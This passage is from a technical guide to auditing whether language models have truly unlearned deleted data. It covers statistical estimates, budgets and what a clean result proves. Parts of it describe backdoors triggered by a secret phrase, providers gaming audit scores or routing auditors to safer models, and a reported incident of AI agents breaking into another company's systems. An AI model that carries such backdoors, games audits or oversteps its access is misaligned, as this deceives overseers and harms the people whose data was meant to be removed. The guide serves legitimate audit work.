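For the 40 leaking facts, the formula gives an estimated total of about 55, so at least 15 or so probably remain to be found. The estimate tends to be too low because it is the smallest total consistent with the counts. Spangher and colleagues also warn that their estimate covers only what their three sources could still produce, not what another source might find.

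These formulas don't work with a search that stops testing a fact once it leaks, as REBEL's does, because every leaking fact then counts as seen once. With $f_1 = 40$ and $f_2 = 0$, the estimated total would be 820, even if the auditor had listed only 200 facts. The auditor needs to keep testing facts after they leak, or use a separate random sample of probes for the estimate.

### Predicting what more probes would find

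Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, use an extension of Good–Turing to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet said. Their method, KnowSum, predicts how many new items would appear if the number of queries grew. If the additional queries are $t$ times as many as those already sent, the basic prediction is

$$t\,n_1 - t^2 n_2 + t^3 n_3 - t^4 n_4 + \dots$$

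where $n_s$ is the number of items seen exactly $s$ times. In the example above, sending as many probes again ($t = 1$) should reveal $20 - 12 + 6 - 2 = 12$ new facts. But with three times as many additional probes, the formula predicts $-48$, which is impossible.

KnowSum avoids such results by giving less weight to the later terms:

$$\hat U(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{k} h_s n_s, \qquad h_s = -(-t)^s \Pr\!\left[\text{Bin}\!\left(k, \tfrac{1}{t+1}\right) \ge s\right]$$

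Here $k$ is the number of terms, and $\text{Bin}$ is the number of successes in $k$ trials that each succeed with probability $1/(t+1)$. With $k = 4$ and $t = 3$, the prediction for the example becomes about 20 new facts.

The researchers asked nine language models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time and repeated the request 30,000 times. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged different names for the same theorem. They also asked for human diseases, 50 at a time in 3,000 requests. ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

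To test the method, the researchers hid part of the responses and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible one. But the published totals are predictions for 100 times as many additional queries, and some of those totals can't be right. For a Mistral model, KnowSum estimated 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, although the second group includes the first. An auditor can run the same test on the audit's own results, and shouldn't predict much further than the test supports.

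Clearer instructions and requests for more theorems at a time also raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total, even though the model's knowledge stayed the same. A Good–Turing estimate from plain questions about Montenegro therefore predicts only what more plain questions would find. To count leaks that appear only in response to reversed questions, the auditor has to include reversed questions in the sample. If no probe produces a leak, these formulas predict zero further leaks, so the auditor needs a different calculation to put an upper limit on what remains.

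## What broad probing costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Sampling replies usually takes most of an audit's budget, and the auditor can calculate the cost before starting. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims that models have improved themselves, makes both points and also shows the value of a trial run. Its three main audits cost $1,465, while small pilots costing $2 in total exposed four of the seven ways such an audit can go wrong.

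Suppose an unlearning audit covers $F$ facts with $P$ probes per fact and $S$ replies per probe. Its cost is

$$C = m\,F P S\,(c_{\text{reply}} + c_{\text{judge}}) + G\,c_{\text{gen}}$$

where $G$ is the number of calls to the generator and each $c$ is the price of one call. The number of models, $m$, is 1 for the unlearned model alone and 2 with a retrained reference. With a fixed set of questions, both models get the same probes, so the auditor pays the generator only once. An adaptive search has to run separately on the reference, which doubles the whole cost.

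### The price of two designs

HANKER's News set has 69,609 questions, so it needs that many replies per model, plus one generator call for each of its 16,912 facts. REBEL's search sends up to 4,220 prompts for each of 400 questions, for a total of up to 1,688,000 replies per model and as many generator calls.

In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* confirmed those prices on 10 October. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, costs 20 times as much. The token lengths below are estimates; those for the generator and the judge are based on the prompts printed in Jiang et al. and Rybak et al.

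| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price of a million calls (Luna) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, several questions about one fact | 900 | 200 | $190 |
| Generator, one search prompt | 450 | 50 | $70 |
| Audited model, one reply | 50 | 100 | $55 |
| Judge, one reply | 500 | 80 | $90 |

The next table uses the same model's prices for all three roles and assumes that the search never stops early.

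| | 69,609 questions | Search on 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, one model | $13 | $363 |
| GPT-6 Luna, with a reference | $23 | $726 |
| GPT-6 Sol, one model | $266 | $7,258 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with a reference | $468 | $14,517 |
| Hours on one rented processor, one model | 4.4 | 108 |
| Hours on one rented processor, with a reference | 7.9 | 216 |

The hours are for running small open models on a rented Nvidia H100, assuming 1,000 output tokens per second across many parallel requests. The auditor should check that speed in a short trial. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives a rate of $4.50 an hour at the cloud company Nebius from October 2026, so 108 hours would cost about $485.

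The audited model may cost much more to run than the generator and judge. At the prices charged for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, the search's 1,688,000 replies alone would cost $9,284.

A search that succeeds takes fewer replies, because it stops at the first leak. With the SimNPO model, 160 questions never leaked, so they used all their prompts and took 675,200 replies in total. With GradDiff, 367 such questions took 1,548,740 replies. A model that has unlearned well therefore takes the most replies to search. An early leak reduces generator calls less than it reduces replies, because Rybak and colleagues' program writes all the prompts for a round before it sends any. A question that leaks on the first rewritten prompt still uses 1,500 generator calls.

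OpenAI halves its prices for batch jobs, which return their results later. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists the same discount and promises results within 24 hours. Batch jobs suit a fixed set of questions, which needs only three batches: one each for the generator, the audited model and the judge. A search with five rounds needs 15 batches, one after another, and could take up to 15 days. It also couldn't save money by stopping in the middle of a round.

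At these prices, people's time can easily cost more than the models. If a judge flags 1% of 100,000 replies and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes more than eight hours.

### Many first attempts or many rounds

Rybak and colleagues compared three ways to schedule the search on a SimNPO model, using the 200 questions of TOFU's 5% task.

| Schedule | Questions that leaked | Their assessment |
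|---|---|---|
| Few rounds with many prompts each | 47.5% | Good results but expensive |
| Balanced | 42.0% | Most efficient |
| Many rounds with few prompts each | 51.0% | Too slow for the gain over the balanced schedule |

Most of the distinct successes came in the first rounds. Some of that is inevitable, since easy questions tend to be found first. Rybak and colleagues combined the wide and balanced schedules for their main experiments.

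The long schedule beat the wide one by only seven questions out of 200, which could easily be chance, and the balanced one by 18. Rybak and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the running time for each schedule, so readers can't check which found the most leaks per prompt or per hour. The results suggest that an auditor should try many different prompts before refining any, and that later rounds can still find leaks the first attempts miss. They don't show how to divide a budget between facts, because every schedule covered the same 200 questions.

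Their baseline, which repeats one fixed prompt for each of the 400 questions in TOFU's 10% task, shows diminishing returns more clearly. The last column below assumes that every question received all its samples.

| Replies per question (SimNPO) | Questions that leaked so far | New leaks per 1,000 additional replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 138 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 165 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 181 | 0.08 |

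The first 40,000 replies revealed 138 of the 181 leaks, and the other 360,000 revealed the remaining 43. An auditor with thousands of untested facts would probably find more leaks by testing those than by repeating the same questions hundreds of times.

### A plan in three stages

Before testing the unlearned model, the auditor should rank the facts by how much harm a leak would do, preferably with the person who requested the deletion. A diagnosis or a home address belongs near the top. The auditor should also draw a random sample from the full list before testing. The audit then has three stages.

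1. Every fact gets one probe. This finds the easy leaks and gives complete fact coverage, though with only one form of question.
2. Each fact in the random sample gets several types of question and several replies to each. The auditor fixes the number of probes in advance and uses this sample to estimate the leak rate.
3. The auditor searches for leaks among the most harmful facts and among other facts that have not leaked so far.

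CART, Zhang and colleagues' program, follows a similar order. After a first pass through the risk categories, every fourth test draws on a stored case, and each of the other tests has a 55% chance of pursuing a known weakness.

The auditor must keep the results of the second and third stages separate, because the search concentrates on facts the auditor chose deliberately rather than at random. Suppose 50 of 500 randomly chosen facts leak, a rate of 10%. The auditor then searches 300 other facts, many of which had already drawn partly correct replies, and 120 of them leak. Combining the two groups gives 170 leaks in 800 facts, or 21%, but the best estimate for the whole list with the second stage's questions is still 10%. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about CART, whose failure rates describe what the search discovered, not how often failures occur in use.

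The auditor can still run the search on a harmful fact from the random sample afterwards. If the fact leaks only during the search, the auditor reports the leak but doesn't count it in the sample's leak rate.

### Dividing 100,000 replies

Suppose the list has 8,000 facts, a retrained reference is available, and the budget of 100,000 replies covers both models.

| Use | Calculation | Replies |
|---|---|---|
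| Pilot | 50 facts × 10 probes × 2 models | 1,000 |
| One probe for every fact | 8,000 facts × 2 models | 16,000 |
| Random sample | 500 facts × 6 question types × 3 replies × 2 models | 18,000 |
| Search on the most harmful facts | 100 facts × 200 prompts × 2 models | 40,000 |
| Search on other facts that have not leaked | 200 facts × 40 prompts × 2 models | 16,000 |
| Repeats of successful prompts | 150 prompts × 10 replies × 2 models | 3,000 |
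| Checks that the model has not changed | 100 probes × 20 days | 2,000 |
| Reserve | | 4,000 |

This would cost about $20 at GPT-6 Luna's prices or $400 at GPT-6 Sol's, including the generator and the judge. With 500 facts in the random sample, an observed leak rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points.

For each of the 100 most harmful facts, the auditor could start with 120 different prompts and then write 10 new versions of each of the best 8, for a total of 200. For each of the other 200 facts, all 40 prompts should be different, since there is too little money to refine them. The full REBEL schedule would need up to 844,000 replies for the 100 most harmful facts alone, on both models.

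These proportions are a starting point. If reversed questions produce leaks far more often than other types in the pilot, the auditor can use more of them in the search. If the forget set is just one person's medical record, the list may have only 50 facts, and nearly all the money can go to the search.

### When to stop

As a simple stopping rule, an auditor can count how many facts leak for the first time in each block of 1,000 probes. If two blocks in a row find none, the auditor switches to another kind of probe for the rest of the budget. If the probes were still finding an average of two new leaks per 1,000, any given pair of blocks would find none only about 2% of the time.

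An auditor who uses all 40 prompts on one fact before starting the next learns little if none of them finds a leak, because the other facts may still leak easily. It is better to give each of the 200 facts five prompts, count the new leaks, and then give each fact five more. The auditor should count only leaks that recur when the prompt is repeated, since judge errors could otherwise be mistaken for new leaks and prolong the search.

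An empty block or a flat discovery curve may mean only that this kind of probe has no more leaks to find. With the IdkDPO model, the last 200,000 replies to the fixed prompt added just one leak, but REBEL's varied prompts produced more than four times as many recorded leaks as the fixed prompt.

The rule should not apply to the random sample, because an auditor who stops sampling when the results look good will tend to report too low a rate. The rule also poorly suits the most harmful facts, where a single leak may justify using the full allowance.

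### Limits on outside auditors

An outside auditor who can afford the probes may still be unable to send them fast enough. If each reply takes three seconds, sending 1,688,000 prompts one at a time takes almost 59 days. With 500 requests in parallel, it takes under three hours. DeepSeek has allowed up to 500 simultaneous requests for its V4 Pro model and 2,500 for V4 Flash, but other developers may allow far fewer.

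Terms of use can also prevent an audit. They may forbid attempts to extract training data or bypass safeguards, which a search for forgotten facts does. Thousands of prompts with false system messages or requests for someone's address can look like an attack, and the developer may block the account. The auditor should get written permission for the methods and the number of queries before starting. Running the random sample early and in random order also helps. If the developer blocks the account halfway through, the completed part is still a random sample.

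Some services filter prompts before they reach the model. The auditor should record blocked prompts separately, because they provide no evidence of what the model remembers.

Even invited investigators may work under tight limits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

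A retrained reference may also be unavailable. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer admits new users, so a new customer can't use it to train even a small-scale reference from one of OpenAI's models.

Finally, the developer may change the model during the audit. The name used to request a model doesn't always identify a fixed version. In DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, for example, "deepseek-v4-flash" stands for a version dated 31 July. OpenAI has similar names for some of its cybersecurity models and says it will redirect them to newer models. The auditor should ask for a fixed version and record the version with every reply.

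Sending the same probes every day can reveal unannounced changes to the model. Fang and colleagues ask obscure numerical questions, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and compare the answers with stored ones. They first measure how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question, then test whether the new answers differ from the stored ones more often than that. But another round of unlearning could leave answers about boiling points unchanged, so the daily set should also include forget-set probes that have already produced leaks. If the version changes, the auditor has to report the results from before and after separately, and draw a new random sample to estimate the new version's leak rate.

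An auditor who sees only a model's replies has weak protection against a developer who tries to mislead them. In one of Goyal and colleagues' simulations, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting this. In their fairness audits, however, more queries and computing power helped more than internal access did. They did not study unlearning, so it is still unknown how many extra probes would make up for lacking access to token probabilities or internal states.

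## What a clean result from a finite audit establishes

One leak can be enough to prove residual knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model twice names the occupation of an invented author's mother in reply to the same prompt, which contains no hint. If a retrained reference model can't do the same, the unlearned model still holds the fact, however many other probes fail. An audit that finds no leaks proves much less. It only puts an upper bound on how often the model leaks in reply to questions like the ones the auditor asked, and that bound depends on how the auditor chose them.

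Drug regulators have the same problem when no patient in a trial experiences a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, says that such a trial doesn't show the drug is free of that side effect. It describes a rule of thumb that regulators use to estimate an upper limit on the risk, which auditors can also use.

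### The rule of three

Suppose a share $p$ of all possible probes would leak. The chance that $n$ independent random probes all miss is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a clean result is unlikely, so the auditor can rule out every value of $p$ that would make its probability less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

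For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 probes produce no leaks, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.1% (3/3,000) with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar queries could produce about 1,000 leaks. The true rate may also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. For 99% confidence, the auditor replaces the 3 with 4.6, which raises the limit to 0.15%.

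The rule also works for subgroups, with the size of the subgroup as $n$. If only 200 of the 3,000 probes were reversed questions, the limit for reversed questions is 1.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In an unlearning audit, thoroughness depends partly on the judge. If the judge recognises only 80% of leaks, the limit becomes $3/(0.8n)$, or 0.125% for 3,000 probes. The auditor can measure this share by giving the judge replies that a person has already marked as leaks.

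Having the same judge rate each reply several times helps little, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for 21 combinations of model and prompt on one benchmark and found that ten ratings by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### When 3,000 probes concern only 100 facts

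The rule assumes that the probes are independent. If the auditor draws 100 facts from a longer list and sends 30 probes on each, the probes on any one fact will tend to succeed or fail together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the standard correction, which replaces $n$ with an effective number of probes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes per fact. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if the probes on a fact leak independently and 1 if either all leak or none do. The paper warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a formula such as the rule of three is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each fact has its own leak rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. The table gives the upper limits from both methods for a clean audit of 3,000 probes on 100 facts.

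| Correlation | Effective number of probes | Limit from the rule of three | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 3% |

In the last row, each fact counts as a single observation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same point about perfectly correlated questions. If the full list has 8,000 facts, about 240 of them could leak in reply to every question without the audit finding any.

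A clean audit can't show which row applies, because replies that all score zero contain no information about correlation. The standard error formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives zero here, which would wrongly suggest that the result is certain. The auditor can use the last row as the worst case, or estimate the correlation from the model's replies before unlearning, although unlearning may have changed it.

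Adding facts helps more than adding probes on the same facts. With a correlation of 0.1, ten times as many probes on the same 100 facts would lower the beta-binomial limit from 0.22% to 0.09%. Spreading those probes over 1,000 facts, with 30 per fact, would lower it to 0.02%.

If the 100 facts are the auditor's whole list and the 30 probes on each fact are independent random draws, the 0.1% limit holds for the average leak rate across the list. But for any single fact, the limit is $3/30$, or 10%, which matters more to a patient whose diagnosis is on the list.

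### Searches, and users who ask in other ways

The rule of three doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because each prompt depends on earlier replies and the prompts are therefore not a random sample of users' questions. If 4,220 such prompts fail to recover a fact, the auditor can't conclude that fewer than 0.07% of users' questions about it would reveal it. The failure is still useful evidence, since the search was designed to find a leak.

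The auditor can estimate how often a search succeeds by treating each whole search as one observation. If the same search fails on all 100 facts chosen at random from the list, it would probably succeed on no more than 3% of the list. That limit applies only to this search with this budget, and a better generator might succeed more often.

The rule also fails if users phrase their questions differently from the auditor's generator. Suppose all 3,000 probes are plain English questions, but 1% of users' queries have text in another language before the question, and half of those leak. The leak rate in use is then 0.5%, five times the limit from the clean audit. The effect of Hindi filler on ELM models shows that such a gap can occur.

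### Forecasting leaks from a small test

A clean test of 1,000 probes doesn't show whether the model came close to leaking. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses near misses to predict what a much larger number of queries would produce. It estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most queries have a tiny probability, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest.

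1. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the line should be roughly straight for the highest scores.
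3. They extend the line. To forecast the worst of 100,000 queries, they find the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose that in a hypothetical test of 1,000 probes, the most leak-prone probe leaks once in 1,000 replies and the tenth most leak-prone leaks once in 100,000. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −3 and −5. If each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here 0.6, it would be −1.8 for the most leak-prone of 10,000 queries and −1.08 for the most leak-prone of 100,000. The latter query would leak about 8% of the time.

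Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

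The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Because the line depends on only ten queries, a different random sample can change the forecast considerably.

Most of these tests used token probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence. An auditor who sees only replies has to repeat each probe many times and count the leaks. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 replies per query. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. But if no reply leaks, every estimated probability is zero and there is no line to fit, so the method can't extrapolate from a replies-only audit that finds no leaks.

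It also assumes that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt their questions to the replies. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and they didn't test unlearned models. But they also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, which matters for any widely used model. If each of a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a leak, we should expect about ten leaks.

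### A model that answers only after one phrase

No finite set of probes can show that every prompt is safe. Suppose a developer builds a system that sends a prompt to the original model if it contains a secret phrase of eight random words, and to a retrained reference model otherwise. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{32}$ possible phrases, so even a billion guesses would almost certainly miss the right one.

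For every probe without the phrase, the replies and token probabilities are those of a model that never saw the data, yet anyone who knows the phrase can recover everything. A better judge or a more careful statistical test can't help. Neither can a forecast, because the other probes contain no near misses. Someone can also train a single model to behave this way in response to a hidden trigger, known as a *backdoor*. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists backdoors among the failures that tests of inputs and outputs don't reliably detect.

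This example is consistent with the rule of three. Users who don't know the phrase won't type it either, so the leak rate in ordinary use can be as low as the audit suggests. But the example rules out the stronger claim that no prompt can recover the data.

### A provider who knows the test

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. For example, the developer could train the model to refuse the auditor's prompts, or block them with an input filter like Thaker and colleagues' name filter.

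Tiwary and colleagues show how a provider could improve an audit statistic directly, although they intend their method to give users evidence of deletion. The first stage trains the unlearned model until their statistic, the average drop in log-probability from the original model, reaches six nats per token on the forget set, while keeping the drop close to zero on the retain set. A drop of six nats makes each token of the forgotten answers about 400 times less likely on average.

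In the second stage, the original model writes the replies that users see. The program compares each draft's probability under the two models and rejects the draft if the drop is too large. It then has the original model write another draft without the rejected draft's main words. The audit score can therefore be excellent while the provider still runs the model trained on the deleted data. The score shows that the two models differ on the forget set, but what users can recover depends on how well the rejection step works. An auditor has to test the system that users reach and ask which models it runs.

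To guard against fitting to the test, the auditor should use probes that the provider hasn't seen, written after the provider has finalized the model version and preferably with a generator the provider doesn't know about. To prove later that they didn't change the probes after seeing the results, the auditor can deposit a copy with a third party or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file before running the audit.

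The probes are no longer secret once the auditor sends them, because the provider can record them. The auditor therefore needs new probes for each new version of the model. The old ones can still serve as a comparison. If a new version leaks on none of 500 old probes but on 15 of 500 new ones of the same kind, the provider has probably fitted the model or a filter to the old set.

A provider may also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a safer model. Auditors who have permission can make this harder by sending some probes from ordinary customer accounts at unannounced times.

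If every user has to go through the filter, the auditor can reasonably test the model and the filter together. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't test them separately. A clean result then applies to the service but not to a copy of the model without the filter.

### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that an audit needs more than black-box access to be rigorous. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors must guess which ones matter, and their choices can bias the result. With access to the weights, auditors could search for harmful prompts more efficiently, examine the activations, and retrain the model to see whether hidden abilities return. Casper and colleagues define black-box access more narrowly than many others do, and treat access to token probabilities as "grey-box".

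Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, provide evidence from unlearned models. They train a simple classifier on a model's activations to tell whether a question came from the forget set. One classifier uses the model before unlearning and another the model after it, and the training pushes the two to make the same predictions. The amount of information that both can extract is

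$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1, f_2}\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\right]$$

$Y$ records whether a question belongs to the forget set, and $B$ and $U$ are the activations before and after unlearning. $H(Y)$ is the initial uncertainty about $Y$, and the other two terms are the uncertainty that remains with each classifier. If half the questions come from the forget set, the maximum is 1 bit. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU.

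| Model | Forget quality | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Forget quality is a p-value, so at the usual 5% level TOFU's test found no significant difference between any of these models and the reference, but their activations do differ. The reference's result of 0.002 bits suggests that the classifiers are not just recognising names or topics in the questions.

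Goel and colleagues measured whether the activations identify a question as part of the forget set, not whether they contain its answer. They also report correlations of 0.45 to 0.71 between their measure and the success of two attacks. A user who can only send prompts can't carry out either attack, because one retrains the model and the other removes a direction from its activations.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a September 2026 study, tried to recover the answers themselves from the hidden states of unlearned models. At each layer, the researchers trained a new decoder on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, then tested it on the other 20%. On MUSE's news articles, models unlearned with NPO and two related methods scored between 0 and 0.3 out of 100 for continuing the text word for word, down from 56.3 before unlearning. The new decoders still recovered a significant amount of the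 text from several layers.

They also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from an RMU model, although Li and colleagues' linear classifier had found almost nothing in the activations of their own RMU model. A stronger method may therefore find what a clean white-box test missed, as it may with a clean black-box test.

The paper reports no results from a retrained model for these tests. A decoder that trains on most of the questions about a TOFU author may learn facts that help it answer the rest, so some of its correct answers may not come from the unlearned model. Running the same procedure on a retrained model would measure how often this happens.

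The models also failed other behavioural tests in the same study. On questions about the news articles, models treated with the five existing unlearning methods scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. When the researchers drew 64 random replies per question, the leakage scores rose to between 83 and 93, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. Some of the apparent leaks may be lucky guesses, but the results suggest that an auditor who saw only the replies could have found leaks by asking questions and repeating them. Like Lee and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, these are evidence against relying on the continuation test alone more than against black-box audits in general.

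Defenders of black-box evidence can also reply that information in the activations doesn't matter to users who have no way to extract it. The theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* supports this to some extent. For a secret $S$, a context $C$ and the next token $Z$, it shows that

$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

The left side is the information the token reveals about the secret. On the right, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the decoder responds to the direction in the activations that carries the secret, and $\mu_S$ is the average activation along that direction for each value of the secret. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, nothing encoded in that direction reaches the output. But the theorem covers only one direction and one step of text generation, so it doesn't rule out that a different prompt could move the same information into a direction the decoder responds to.

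*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that this access shows how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. That argument holds only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

What a clean result establishes depends on what the provider claims. If it claims that users of an online service can't obtain certain facts, varied and secret probes test that directly, and information in the activations gives the auditor a reason to keep looking. If the provider plans to release the weights, the audit must include retraining, which undid RMU's effect when reworded questions did not. If the provider claims to have removed the data's influence from the model, no set of replies can confirm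 it. The auditor then needs the weights and what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, code and development records.

### Wording the verdict

When no probe produces a leak, an audit report should state what the auditor tested, how they chose the probes, what they could see and what the result leaves open. It shouldn't state that the model "has forgotten" the data or "contains no residual knowledge". The example below uses invented figures. It calculates the limit from the number of facts instead of the number of probes, so it doesn't need an assumption about how strongly probes on the same fact are correlated.

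> From 1 to 12 September 2026, the auditor tested version 4.2 of the model through the provider's public service, with its filters on, and could see replies but not token probabilities, weights or activations. The audit covered a list of 8,000 hard-to-guess facts that the provider had agreed to remove. The auditor chose 500 of them at random and sent six probes on each: a direct question, two paraphrases, a reversed question, a sentence to complete and a question about a related fact. Two language models wrote the 3,000 probes after the provider had fixed the version, and the provider did not see them in advance. Before unlearning, the model had answered at least one of the six probes correctly for every fact in the sample. In the audit, it refused 1,140 probes and gave wrong or irrelevant answers to the rest, so the auditor found no leaks. In a separate check, the judge recognised 190 of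 200 known leaks. Allowing for leaks the judge may have missed, the 95% upper limit is about 50 of the 8,000 facts leaking under the same test. The auditor also searched for leaks of the 100 most harmful facts, with 200 prompts for each, and found none, but this search does not support an estimate of how often leaks occur in use. The audit did not test prompts in languages other than English, conversations of more than one turn, or further training of the model. It does not show that the provider has removed the data's influence from the model, or that no prompt can recover the data.
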